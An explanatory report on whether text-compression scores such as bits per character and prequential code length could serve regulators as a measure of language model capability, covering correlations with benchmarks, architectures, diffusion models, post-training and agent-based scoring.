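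The image and speech results are weaker evidence of capability than they may seem. A piece of 2,048 bytes is a thumbnail or a fraction of a second of sound, and a model can compress it just by using the fact that neighbouring pixels or samples tend to be alike. It can do this better than PNG without recognising what is in the picture.

### Counting the size of the model

The receiver can decompress the file only with a copy of the model. If the sender has to transmit the model too, the total is what information theorists call a two-part code:

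total length = L(model) + L(data given model)

According to the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best model of some data is the one that minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the number of bits needed to specify the model, and the second is the sum of −log₂ p over the data, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data.

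The first term prevents cheating. Without it, a "model" that was just a stored copy of the test text would give every token a probability of 1 and compress the text to zero bits. A two-part code counts the stored copy towards the total, so storing the text gives no advantage. A more complicated model lowers the total only if it saves more bits on the data than its longer description adds.

But for today's models, the first term is far larger than the second. Delétang and colleagues stored each parameter in two bytes, so Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and they used it to compress only one gigabyte of data. Its score in the last column of the table is therefore 14,008.3%. Compressing the parameters hardly helps. Gzip reduced those of a 38-million-parameter model to only 92.2% of their original size.

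With enough data, a large model can outperform a standard compressor even when its own size is counted. If Chinchilla kept compressing text to 8.3% of its original size, it would overtake LZMA2's 23.0% once there was more than about 950 gigabytes to compress. This is the model's 140 gigabytes divided by the difference between the two rates, 140 ÷ (0.230 − 0.083) ≈ 950. Delétang and colleagues estimate that such models need terabytes of data to achieve a worthwhile score with their size included. They also found that every dataset has an ideal model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bytes than they remove from the compressed data.

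This makes the two-part code a poor measure of capability. On any test text of manageable size, the 3.2-million-parameter model scores far better than Chinchilla, so a threshold based on this score could regulate the small model and exempt Chinchilla, the more capable one. A regulator would have to leave the parameters out of the score and instead guard against stored answers by testing on text that did not exist when the model was trained.

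### Scoring a model while it learns

The prequential (short for "predictive sequential") code accounts for the model without transmitting its parameters. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) explain it with a sender and a receiver who agree in advance on an architecture, a training method and a random seed, so that both can train identical models. They then proceed as follows.

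1. The untrained model makes its predictions for the first block of data, and the sender uses them to encode the block. The predictions are poor, so this takes many bits.
2. The receiver decodes the block. Both sides train their copies of the model on it.
3. The sender encodes the second block with the improved model, both sides train on that block as well, and they continue until the data runs out.

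The total length is

L_preq = Σ −log₂ p(block i | model trained on blocks 1 to i − 1)

By the end, the receiver has all the data and can reproduce the trained model, even though the sender never transmitted its parameters. The information in the parameters arrived as part of the extra bits needed to correct the model's early, less accurate predictions. A model also can't improve its score by memorising the data, because it has to predict each block before it trains on it. The sender must also transmit the training program, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out, but the program is tiny compared with the parameters of a large model.

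Blier and Ollivier tested both codes on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories. They used each code to send the categories to someone who already had the images. Without any model, this takes 166,000 bits. A two-part code using a model with a million 32-bit parameters takes 32 million bits for the parameters alone, about 200 times as many. The prequential code took 45,300 bits, with a model that classified 93% of new images correctly, which shows that large networks do compress their data when the code is less wasteful.

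The prequential code has a weakness that Blier and Ollivier call the catch-up phenomenon. A large model can predict badly when it has seen few examples, and its total code length then takes a long time to recover. In their experiment, the best model predicted each new image better than random guessing after 1,000 examples, but its total code length was not shorter than that of random guessing until 5,000.

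A language model's prequential code length can be calculated from its training record. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes a 2023 talk, *Compression for AGI*, in which the AI researcher Jack Rae argued that the ability to compress is the same as intelligence. Rae proposed measuring this ability by the area under the training loss curve.

*Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) derives why this works. At each step the training software takes a batch of B tokens, computes the model's average loss L_t on it, and only then adjusts the parameters. Encoding that batch would therefore cost B × L_t nats, and encoding the whole training text costs

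L_preq ≈ B × (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T) ÷ ln 2 bits

where T is the number of steps. The sum in the brackets is the area under the loss curve. The formula holds only if the model sees each piece of text once. On a second pass the loss is lower because the model has met the text before, and the receiver would already have it anyway.

If the loss in the first section's training run of 15 trillion tokens averaged 1.9 nats per token, the text would compress to about 5.1 terabytes, from 60 terabytes at four characters per token. The model's 70 billion parameters take up 0.14 terabytes at two bytes each, so even if the sender had to transmit them separately, the total would grow by less than 3%. Model size therefore hardly matters on a full training corpus, though it ruined Chinchilla's score on one gigabyte.

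Rae's measure depends on both how fast a model learned and how well it predicts at the end. Suppose two models each train on four blocks of 1,000 tokens. The first needs 8, 5, 4 and 3.5 bits per token on successive blocks, a total of 20,500 bits. The second needs 6, 4, 3.6 and 3.5, a total of 17,100. Both predict the last block equally well, and their BPC on new text might well be the same, but the second model's prequential code is 3,400 bits shorter. Learning speed interests researchers, but a regulator worried about misuse has little reason to treat the slower learner as less dangerous. Ren also warns that optimising directly for learning speed is risky, because a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it.

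Researchers also use the prequential code to estimate how much a model has learned. They take the code's length and subtract the number of bits the finished model would need for the same data. They interpret the difference, called the regret, as the information now stored in the parameters. In the example above, if both finished models need 3.4 bits per token, the regret is 6,900 bits for the first and 3,500 for the second.

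This interpretation began as a rule of thumb, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses it but says it is not rigorous. Yang and colleagues have since proved a version of it for models that fit their training data almost perfectly. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, the regret also had a correlation above 0.9 with how much worse a model did on new images than on its training images. The proof may not apply to large language models trained on a single pass through their data, because their fit to that data is not near-perfect.

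### What a regulator could compute

To measure BPC, a regulator needs only the finished model and some fresh text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), which compares compression with benchmark scores, also uses finished models to compress outside text. The measurement takes little computation. Ten million characters are about 2.5 million tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP to process them, which a single A100 chip at full speed would finish in about 20 minutes.

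The regulator needs the probability the model gave to each token, which a chat window doesn't show. Even Delétang and colleagues could get probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step from the large models, although they found that these covered nearly all of the distribution. A regulator would have to require developers either to provide the probabilities or to run the test under supervision.

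The rules would also have to fix how much preceding text the model may use for each prediction, because more context usually improves compression. For example, when Delétang and colleagues made gzip compress Wikipedia in pieces of 2,048 bytes, its score worsened from 32.3% to 48.1%.

The prequential code requires the loss at every step of training, which only the developer has. An outsider would have to repeat the training run to check the developer's record. Computing the code exactly is infeasible because it requires retraining the model from scratch for every new example, so *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) processes the examples in blocks.

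A more serious problem is that developers train on different data. *Requential Coding* (2026) points out that random or unpredictable material lengthens the code even if the model learns little from it. A developer who trained on simple, repetitive text would therefore get a lower loss curve than one who trained on research papers. *Requential Coding* proposes a code whose length does not depend on how random the data is, but this code also describes a training process. A regulator could make the original code comparable by having every developer train on the same standard text, but each developer would have to pay for an extra training run, and the result would describe a model that nobody intends to release.

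## Whether better compression goes with higher capability

A BPC score would help a regulator only if models that compress text better are also more capable. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues compared compression with benchmark scores for 31 public models. Such a comparison might show only that BPC ranks models roughly correctly, or also that it predicts a model's score on a particular test, or even that models are capable because they compress well. A correct ranking could be enough for some laws, but if a law uses a BPC limit to represent a given level of skill, BPC must also predict test scores.

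### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested three areas of ability and matched each with its own kind of text. They used the newest text they could get, from June to October 2023, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They gave every model 1,900 tokens of context.

| Area | Text to compress | Benchmarks | Correlation with BPC | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
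| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages, 131 million characters | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| Coding | Mainly Python code, 98 million characters | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers, 101 million characters | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 |
| All three | Average of the three BPC figures | 12 | −0.931 | 3.1 |

A correlation of −1 would mean every model lies exactly on a falling straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The sign is negative because a lower BPC goes with a higher score. The error is the root-mean-square distance between the models' actual scores and the line.

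Nineteen of the models are general-purpose models from developers such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. The other twelve specialise in code or mathematics and are included only in the results for their own area. All 31 are base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. The relation also holds for most individual benchmarks, which surprised Huang and colleagues because individual benchmark scores are noisy.

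Huang and colleagues got a closer fit in mathematics partly by leaving out Alibaba's three Qwen models, because these did much better than their BPC suggested. Qwen-72b averaged 58%, while Llemma-34b, a specialist mathematics model with almost the same BPC, averaged 42%. They suspected that Qwen had been trained on questions from two of the benchmarks, since it gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable words in those questions. If they are right, comparing scores with BPC revealed inflated results. But practice on mathematics problems can also make a model better at mathematics without helping it predict research papers, and in that case BPC understates what the model can do.

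The other decision was how to present MMLU questions, which normally come with four answer options. Huang and colleagues showed each model only the question and took whichever option it rated most likely, because they thought some models had been trained on the multiple-choice format. With the usual format, Qwen-72b's score rose from 54.5% to 77.4%, while Falcon-7b's fell from 41.9% to 27.7%, close to chance. The correlation between BPC and MMLU scores weakened from −0.89 to −0.66, and the error grew from 2.1 points to 9.8.

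### What the error means close to a legal line

The published figures for knowledge and common sense give a line of about

score = 139 × (1 − BPC)

Suppose a law covers models that score at least 60 on these five benchmarks, and the regulator tests BPC instead. On the fitted line, a score of 60 corresponds to a BPC of 0.569. Six of the 19 general models compress at least that well, and all six score above 60. One other model, Yi-34b, scores 61.8, but the test would miss it because its BPC is 0.572. The BPC limit therefore classifies 18 of the 19 models correctly, though this is an easy test because the line was fitted to the same models.

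Compression ranks models of similar ability less reliably. The line predicts about 58 points for Llama-2-13b and 53 for Qwen-14b, but Qwen-14b scored slightly higher, at 56.1 against 55.7.

The prediction error across all 12 benchmarks is 3.1 points. If errors follow a bell curve, a model whose predicted score is 3.1 points below the legal threshold has about a one-in-six chance of scoring above it. At twice that distance, the chance is about one in forty. BPC could therefore classify models far from the threshold, but a regulator would need another test for those close to it.

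Testing on more text would not help much. When Huang and colleagues drew three fresh samples of web text, a model's BPC typically varied by 0.002, which corresponds to about 0.3 points on the line above. They found that the correlation stops improving at about three million characters. Some of the remaining error comes from the benchmarks, since rewording a prompt can change a score by several points. A developer who disputed a BPC result would have no exact measure of capability to cite instead.

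### A straight line or a curve

In the preprint *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models that specialise in code. At first they found no clear relation between BPC and scores.

Xuyang and colleagues attribute this partly to poor elicitation. Base models often answer a programming question in the wrong format, or write a placeholder such as "todo", so the scoring software finds no code to run. Other models were trained on instructions and answers during pre-training, which inflates their scores. The researchers therefore gave every model a short period of extra training, called format annealing, on 4,995 examples laid out like the benchmarks' questions and answers. They took the examples from sources that were probably already in the models' training data, so that the models would learn the format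 but no new programming. The training stops once fewer than 1% of a model's answers are empty. On a Python test, it reduced the number of empty answers from StarCoder2-3B, a small model, from 136 to one.

After this step, models with formatting problems moved up towards a common curve, and some high scorers moved down towards it. The training may have taught more than format, because some examples imitate the benchmarks' own tasks. The curve describes the retrained models, which differ slightly from the ones their developers released.

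The curve fits the logarithm of the score:

log(score) = a − b × BPC

Here a and b are constants. The correlation between BPC and log(score) was −0.956 on 17 million characters of recent public code. On this curve, each fall in BPC of a given size multiplies the score by the same factor, instead of adding the same number of points as it would on a straight line. The same improvement in compression therefore adds more points for a model that already scores well.

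Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was the part of this curve where models compress well and the curve looks nearly straight. Their formula only partly supports this. Any short stretch of a smooth curve looks straight, but their curve gets steeper as BPC falls instead of straightening out. They also report an error of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for a straight line, but one error may be in units of log(score) and the other in units of score. The shape of the relationship is therefore still uncertain.

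The shape of the relationship between BPC and test scores matters. Suppose models with a BPC of 0.40 score 20% on a coding test and models with a BPC of 0.30 score 40%. A straight line and a logarithmic curve can both pass through these two points.

| BPC | Score on the straight line | Score on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 30% | 28% |
| 0.30 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 57% |
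| 0.20 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 70% | 113% |

Between a BPC of 0.40 and 0.30, the straight line and the curve differ by less than 2 points, which is smaller than the 4-point error in Huang and colleagues' coding results. A regulator with data only from that range could hardly tell them apart. But if the law is meant to cover models that score 60%, the limit should be a BPC of 0.20 according to the straight line and about 0.24 according to the curve. If the regulator chose 0.20 and the curve was right, the law would miss models scoring almost 80%. The curve can't continue indefinitely either, since it soon predicts a score above 100%.

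Extrapolation is hard to avoid in this kind of law because legislators want a limit that covers models stronger than most existing ones, and they have the fewest data points for such models.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Some abilities show no trend until a model is good enough. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies of each model throughout training and tested them on 12 benchmarks.

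On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese sets of mathematics word problems), the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed. The threshold was the same for all three model sizes, and models with the same loss generally had the same scores whatever their size. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of text, and their results mostly fell on the same curves.

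Other researchers had objected that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, so a model could improve slowly without its score rising. Du and colleagues checked this on the two exams with measures that change gradually, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, and still found the threshold.

Later work gives this some support. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained models of several sizes on an artificial prediction task and found that a given ability appeared at about the same loss in nearly all of them. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes later attempts to explain the thresholds through processes inside the network, such as competition between memorising and generalising.

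Loss is a less reliable guide to capability across a wider range of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the results of *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which had found that loss predicts a model's average score over many tasks. Scores on only 18 of the 46 individual tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse, varied too much to follow or showed no trend. The trend for the same task could also differ between laboratories. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, followed a clean trend in one set of models and an irregular one in another, where the researchers had used fewer answer choices.

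This is consistent with the results of Huang and colleagues, who deliberately chose well-trained models that already had the abilities in question and who mostly report averages. But it limits what a regulator could infer from their linear trend, because an average can rise smoothly while the score for one ability within it stays at zero and then rises quickly. If the law is meant to cover that ability, a regulator could not foresee its appearance from a trend fitted to weaker models.

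A regulator also could not write the figure of 2.2 into a rule, because it depends on the training text and the tokenizer. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model on a shared public text and correcting for the tokenizer, much as BPC does. Someone would then have to find the threshold again for each ability, and could do so only after a model had crossed it.

### How the choice of text changes the ranking

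Huang and colleagues got their high correlations by measuring compression on text that matched the ability being tested. When they compared mathematics scores with BPC on web pages instead of mathematics papers, the correlation weakened to −0.62 and the error grew to 8.9 points. The correlation between knowledge scores and BPC on code, also a mismatch, was stronger, at −0.83. For a test in which models solve mathematics problems by writing short programs, BPC on code and mathematics papers together gave a correlation of −0.93, compared with −0.73 for code alone and −0.79 for the papers alone.

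The models' ranking can also change depending on which text is used. The table gives the BPC of four of Huang and colleagues' general models, with their ranks among all 19.

| Model | Web pages | Python code | Mathematics papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 0.527 (1st) | 0.287 (6th) | 0.429 (5th) |
| Jamba-52b | 0.542 (2nd) | 0.244 (1st) | 0.417 (3rd) |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 0.559 (5th) | 0.274 (3rd) | 0.394 (1st) |
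| Qwen-14b | 0.620 (14th) | 0.285 (5th) | 0.450 (9th) |

Llama-2-70b and Qwen-14b have almost identical average scores over the 12 benchmarks, at about 47%. But a regulator who ranked models by how well they compress web pages would put Llama-2-70b first and Qwen-14b near the bottom. Qwen-14b's average may be inflated by the mathematics questions it had probably seen.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, found the same thing in newer models. They measured how well 80 base models compress 14 kinds of text, all collected in July 2026, and reported the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Llama-3.1-8B compressed news to 8.01%, better than the 8.25% of Qwen3.5-35B, a much newer model with over four times as many parameters. On mathematics papers the Qwen model was well ahead, at 5.78% against 6.36%. Which model compresses better also depends on the language. On non-English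 encyclopedia articles, Ministral-3-3B beat OLMo-3-32B, which has more than eight times as many parameters. *Information Capacity* (2025), which uses compression to measure a model's efficiency, found that the Llama and Gemma models did poorly on Chinese text compared with models from Chinese companies.

Averaging over many kinds of text still requires choosing how much weight each kind gets. Tan and colleagues weight their 14 categories equally, but five of these are scientific papers and five are code or software documents. On that average, Qwen3.5-35B scores 6.24% and Mistral-Small-24B scores 6.28%, where lower is better. If fiction, news, encyclopedias, science and code each counted for a fifth, Mistral-Small-24B would come out ahead, with 7.12% against 7.28%. A company whose model was near the regulatory limit would therefore have good reason to dispute the weights.

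Lourie and colleagues show that the choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion about which training data is better. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models did better when loss on C4 was equal, but the C4 models did better when loss on program code was equal.

A regulator could measure compression on text chosen for a particular risk, such as code to assess the risk of cyberattacks or biology papers to assess the risk of biological weapons. Huang and colleagues say that nobody has a method for finding the best text for a given ability. Their benchmarks test general knowledge, programming and mathematics, so their results can't show whether models that compress biology papers better are also more skilled at making a pathogen.

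Tan and colleagues' study is also a partial replication. It found that models that compress technical text better tend to score higher on MMLU, the only benchmark it used. Huang and colleagues' result for 12 benchmarks still rests on models from early 2024 or earlier. Xuyang and colleagues tested newer models, but only on code, and they say their fit is not accurate enough to calculate a benchmark score from BPC.

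### Whether compression explains capability

Even a perfect correlation would not show that models are capable because they compress well. Developers lower a model's loss by making it larger and training it on more text, and these changes might raise its scores for other reasons. Du and colleagues found that size made no further difference to scores once two models had the same loss, which supports the view that better compression explains higher capability. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) similarly found that models with equal loss on the same training data have similar losses on many other tasks.

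A stricter test is to change one detail of training and see whether loss and capability change together. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Models with lower loss usually did better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups of models, some with lower loss did worse. *Nexus* (2026) tested a training method that leaves the loss almost unchanged but improves benchmark scores. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) found mismatches between loss and scores in very deep networks.

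Chance explains some of these mismatches. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways of training a model with 150 million parameters. Every method that altered the training data had a lower loss and a higher average score than ordinary training, but the method with the lowest loss had only the second-highest score. Individual scores are very noisy at that size, and a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponds to only one or two points.

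*Nexus* found its improvement across several datasets and model sizes, so noise is a less likely explanation there. Two models can therefore predict text equally well and still differ in what they can do. BPC could still be used to rank models that are far apart, but this finding counts against the idea that compression alone determines capability.

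## How compression scores hold up across architectures, post-training and agents

To compute a compression score, a tester needs the probability that a model assigns to each token of a text it did not generate. Most language models produce these probabilities in normal operation, but some newer designs give only an upper limit on the number of bits needed to encode the text. Post-training and run-time reasoning can also make a model more capable without improving its score.

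### Architectures that give exact probabilities

Most language models are transformers that generate text from left to right. For each new token, a transformer uses the earlier tokens to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A dense transformer uses all its parameters each time, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Recurrent and state-space models, such as Mamba, carry forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens instead of going back to the tokens themselves. All these designs give a probability for each next token, so a tester can add up −log₂ p in the same way, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

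The same compression score could indicate different levels of capability in different architectures. Huang and colleagues tested Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, and Jamba-52B, which combines transformer, Mamba and mixture-of-experts layers. Both fitted the same line as the dense transformers, though two models are not much evidence.

Two models can also compress text about equally well despite a large difference in compute. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE has 14.3 billion parameters but uses only 2.7 billion for each token. In the tests in *Information Capacity*, it needed 2.90 bits per token, while the dense Qwen1.5 with 14 billion parameters needed 2.94. The MoE model did less than a fifth of the computation. If both had trained on the same amount of text, their training compute would differ by about the same factor.

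### Training data matters more than architecture

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, in *LLMs on the Line*, tested the effect of architecture more thoroughly. They compared Llama and GPT models, which are transformers, with Mamba, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, or copies saved during training. For each checkpoint they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions. The checkpoints from any one training set-up lie close to a curve:

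test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are constants fitted to the results. The researchers then changed one part of the set-up at a time and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while changing the architecture or tokenizer moved it only slightly, and model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference. The table shows four of the models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. All four have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that none of them was trained on. HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense.

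| Training data | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag loss | MMLU loss | PIQA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.14 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.18 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 3.73 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 3.76 |

Switching the architecture between Mamba and Llama changes five of the six test losses by 0.05 or less, while switching the training data between the Pile and C4 changes them by 0.3 to 0.9. The models trained on C4 do better on HellaSwag and PIQA and worse on MMLU, so the differences nearly cancel out in an average over the study's tests. A regulator who looked only at averages might not notice them.

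A BPC limit based on today's models could therefore misclassify a model trained on an unusual mix of data, even if its architecture is standard. Regulators would have trouble correcting for this because many developers keep their training data secret.

The result has limits. The models the researchers trained themselves were very small by current standards. Test loss can also fall without the model getting more answers right. On one science test, Mamba's loss followed the expected curve, but its answers were never better than guessing. A group of existing models strayed from the curve, possibly because they share one set of parameters between their first and last layers. The study covered only models that predict text from left to right.

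### Tokenizers and context length

Correcting for token length can change how models rank. In the *Information Capacity* tests, Llama-3.1-8B needed fewer bits per token than Qwen3-8B (2.82 against 2.87). But Qwen's tokens are longer, so it compressed the text slightly more, to 8.5% of its original size against Llama's 8.6%.

Some compression scores, unlike BPC, depend on the tokenizer. *Information Capacity* divides the bits saved per token by a measure of run-time computation, after subtracting a constant. It gives GLM-4-9B a score of 0.229 and Llama-3.1-8B a score of 0.178, although the two models compress text by almost the same proportion. The researchers found that token length is the dominant factor in their score. This dependence on token length is reasonable in a measure of efficiency, but BPC is the better choice for a regulator who wants to measure capability.

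Context length has a modest effect. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced Qwen3-8B's bits per token by 1.8% and GLM-4-9B's by 3.3%. Doubling the size of the Qwen model from 4 to 8 billion parameters reduced its bits per token by 5.2%. Differences in context could therefore change the order of models with similar scores. A rule could set the same context length for every model in characters rather than tokens, because 1,024 of GLM's tokens contain about 6% more text than 1,024 of Llama's.

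The way the tester divides a long text also affects the score. If the tester cuts it into separate pieces, the model has to predict the start of each piece with almost no context. Xuyang and colleagues slide a window along the text, moving it forward by a quarter of its length each time and counting only the tokens in the newest quarter, so every token after the first window has at least three quarters of a window before it. They use each model's own window length, which favours models with long windows. Huang and colleagues give every model the same context length, which is fairer for short tasks but doesn't measure skill with long documents.

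### Diffusion models and multimodal systems

A diffusion language model can write text in orders other than left to right. The most common kind, masked diffusion, starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. The probability of a text is the sum over all the orders in which the model could have produced it. Ten tokens filled in one at a time have 3.6 million possible orders, so the full sum is infeasible to compute for a page of text.

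Researchers usually report a bound instead, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Suppose a model can fill in a two-token text in two equally likely orders, and assigns it a probability of 0.2 in one order and 0.05 in the other. The true probability is the average, 0.125, which corresponds to 3 bits. The ELBO averages the bits for each order, 2.32 and 4.32, and gives 3.32. This method can overstate the number of bits but never understate it. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) therefore reports BPC as an upper bound for diffusion models and as an exact value for models that write from left to right.

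A law that covered every model below a certain BPC could miss a diffusion model whose true score was under the limit but whose bound was above it. A standard correction would not help because, according to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), the gap between the bound and the true score differs between kinds of diffusion model, and researchers generally can't calculate it.

*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute exact values for many masked diffusion models. The leading ones choose which blank to fill by a fixed rule, such as taking the position where the model is most confident, so only one order can produce a given text. The tester replays that order, puts in the true token at each step, and adds up the bits. If the rule chose the first order in the two-token example, the text would take 2.32 bits.

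Using the exact value still leaves a gap with ordinary models. Turok and colleagues report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the number of bits per token. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B had a bound of 15.29 and an exact perplexity of 14.50, compared with 7.94 for Llama 3 8B. The exact perplexities correspond to about 3.9 bits per token for LLaDA and 3.0 for Llama, although perplexity also depends on the tokenizer. Yet *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced LLaDA, found it competitive overall with the same Llama model on benchmarks.

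Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Among the models they trained with 1.7 billion parameters, one type of diffusion model beat the left-to-right model on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, despite having worse perplexity. They conclude that perplexity is informative within one family of diffusion models but can mislead across families. A BPC limit fitted to left-to-right models would probably underestimate the capability of diffusion models. This could matter in practice because *LLaDA2.0* (2025) scaled diffusion models to 100 billion parameters and reported a benchmark average of 73.2, against 73.6 for a comparable Qwen3 model.

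The exact method also needs more computation. A left-to-right model can score a piece of text in one pass, but a diffusion model may need one pass per token. For a 70-billion-parameter model, scoring ten million characters in pieces of 1,900 tokens would take about 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or three and a half weeks on a single A100 at full speed, which is still tiny compared with training. A regulator would also have to specify the rule for filling in blanks, because the same network gives different probabilities under different rules.

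Other diffusion models may allow only a bound. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes a model that works on a continuous representation of text instead of tokens. Drawing more samples can tighten its bound, but an exact value is impossible if the part that turns the representation back into text also gives only a bound. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends stating whether a reported value is exact or a bound, along with the units, tokenizer and context length.

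Compression scores are harder to apply to multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. A model that reads images but writes only text assigns no probability to the images. Testers can convert an image's bytes into text characters, as Delétang and colleagues did, but a good score then doesn't necessarily mean that the model understands the picture. *Information Capacity* suggests that models that turn images into tokens could compress them directly, but their scores would be hard to compare with those of models that process images differently.

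### Why post-training worsens the score

Post-training rewards good answers instead of accurate prediction, so it can shift probability towards one successful way of answering and away from equally correct ones.

Suppose there are four correct ways to word an answer. A base model gives each a probability of 10%, so it answers correctly 40% of the time. After post-training, it gives 85% to one wording and 2% to each of the others, so it answers correctly 91% of the time. Now suppose a test text uses the four wordings equally often. The base model needs 3.3 bits to encode each answer, and the post-trained model needs 4.3 on average. Post-training has made the model much more reliable but worse at compressing the text.

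Researchers have observed this shift. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a model's original solutions became less probable, whether they were right or wrong. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models can produce random outcomes with the right frequencies. In the OLMo-2 family, the frequencies moved further from the target after each stage of post-training. Further pre-training of a Qwen model on code had no such effect, so instruction tuning seems to be the cause, rather than extra training in general.

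Post-training can make a model much worse at compressing text. The scores in *Information Capacity* imply that Seed-OSS-36B compressed mixed text to about 7.9% of its original size before post-training and 9.7% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with about a twentieth of the parameters, compressed the same collection to 9.6%. A regulator who tested the released, post-trained version of Seed-OSS-36B would therefore rate it slightly below the much smaller model. The loss tends to be largest in the newest models, because their developers use more elaborate post-training.

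Post-training can worsen a model's predictions overall while improving them on some kinds of text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) found that post-training raised the perplexity of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by more than 4, and that of a similar OLMo model by nearly 3. But the two Llama versions clearly differed on 26 features of text, and the chat version predicted 17 of them better, including several features of narrative style.

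Huang and colleagues tested only base models because they consider fine-tuned models to be "no longer general-purpose compressors". A regulator could do the same, but the score would leave out everything that post-training adds. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI believes, the two models would have the same base score despite their very different test results. Compression scores can also miss the effect of instruction data used during pre-training. The developers of Seed-OSS released one base model trained with such data and one without it. The data improved some benchmark results but left compression almost unchanged.

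### Reasoning models and agents

A compression test also gives a model no chance to work through a problem before predicting the answer. Suppose a text says that 4,817 × 6,203 = 29,879,851. To compress it well, the model has to give a high probability to each digit before seeing it. If the model can only guess at random, the eight digits take about 27 bits. A reasoning model could work out the product in a few lines, and an agent, a system that lets a model use tools and act over many steps, could use a calculator. The digits would then take almost no bits, but an ordinary compression test makes a single pass over the text and includes no such steps.

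In June 2026, Qin and Zhang proposed scoring the whole system instead. In their method, a sender wants a receiver to reconstruct a target, such as an answer or a story. Both know the task and can use the same model and tools, so the sender transmits only the information the receiver still needs. A more capable system should need fewer bits.

If the receiver must reproduce an exact text, the sender uses arithmetic coding. If many results would be acceptable, the sender can use what Qin and Zhang call seed coding. A random seed is a number that fixes a model's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same output. The sender tries seeds from a list of N until one produces an acceptable result, then transmits that seed's position in the list, which takes log₂ N bits (5 bits for 32 seeds). If no seed works, the sender falls back on arithmetic coding. One extra bit indicates which method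 the sender used.

Qin and Zhang measured how many bits different aids save.

| Task | Aid | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text with every line reversed | A tool that reverses lines | 2.88 per byte | 0.74 per byte |
| 100 chess games | A list of the legal moves | 9.83 per move | 6.55 per move |
| Hidden parts of 100 proteins | A similar protein as a template | 201 per protein | 117 per protein |
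| Proteins that meet the checks for their family | Feedback from an automatic checker | 403 per protein | 28 per protein |
| 100 factual questions | Relevant documents | 24.5 per answer | 6.2 per answer |

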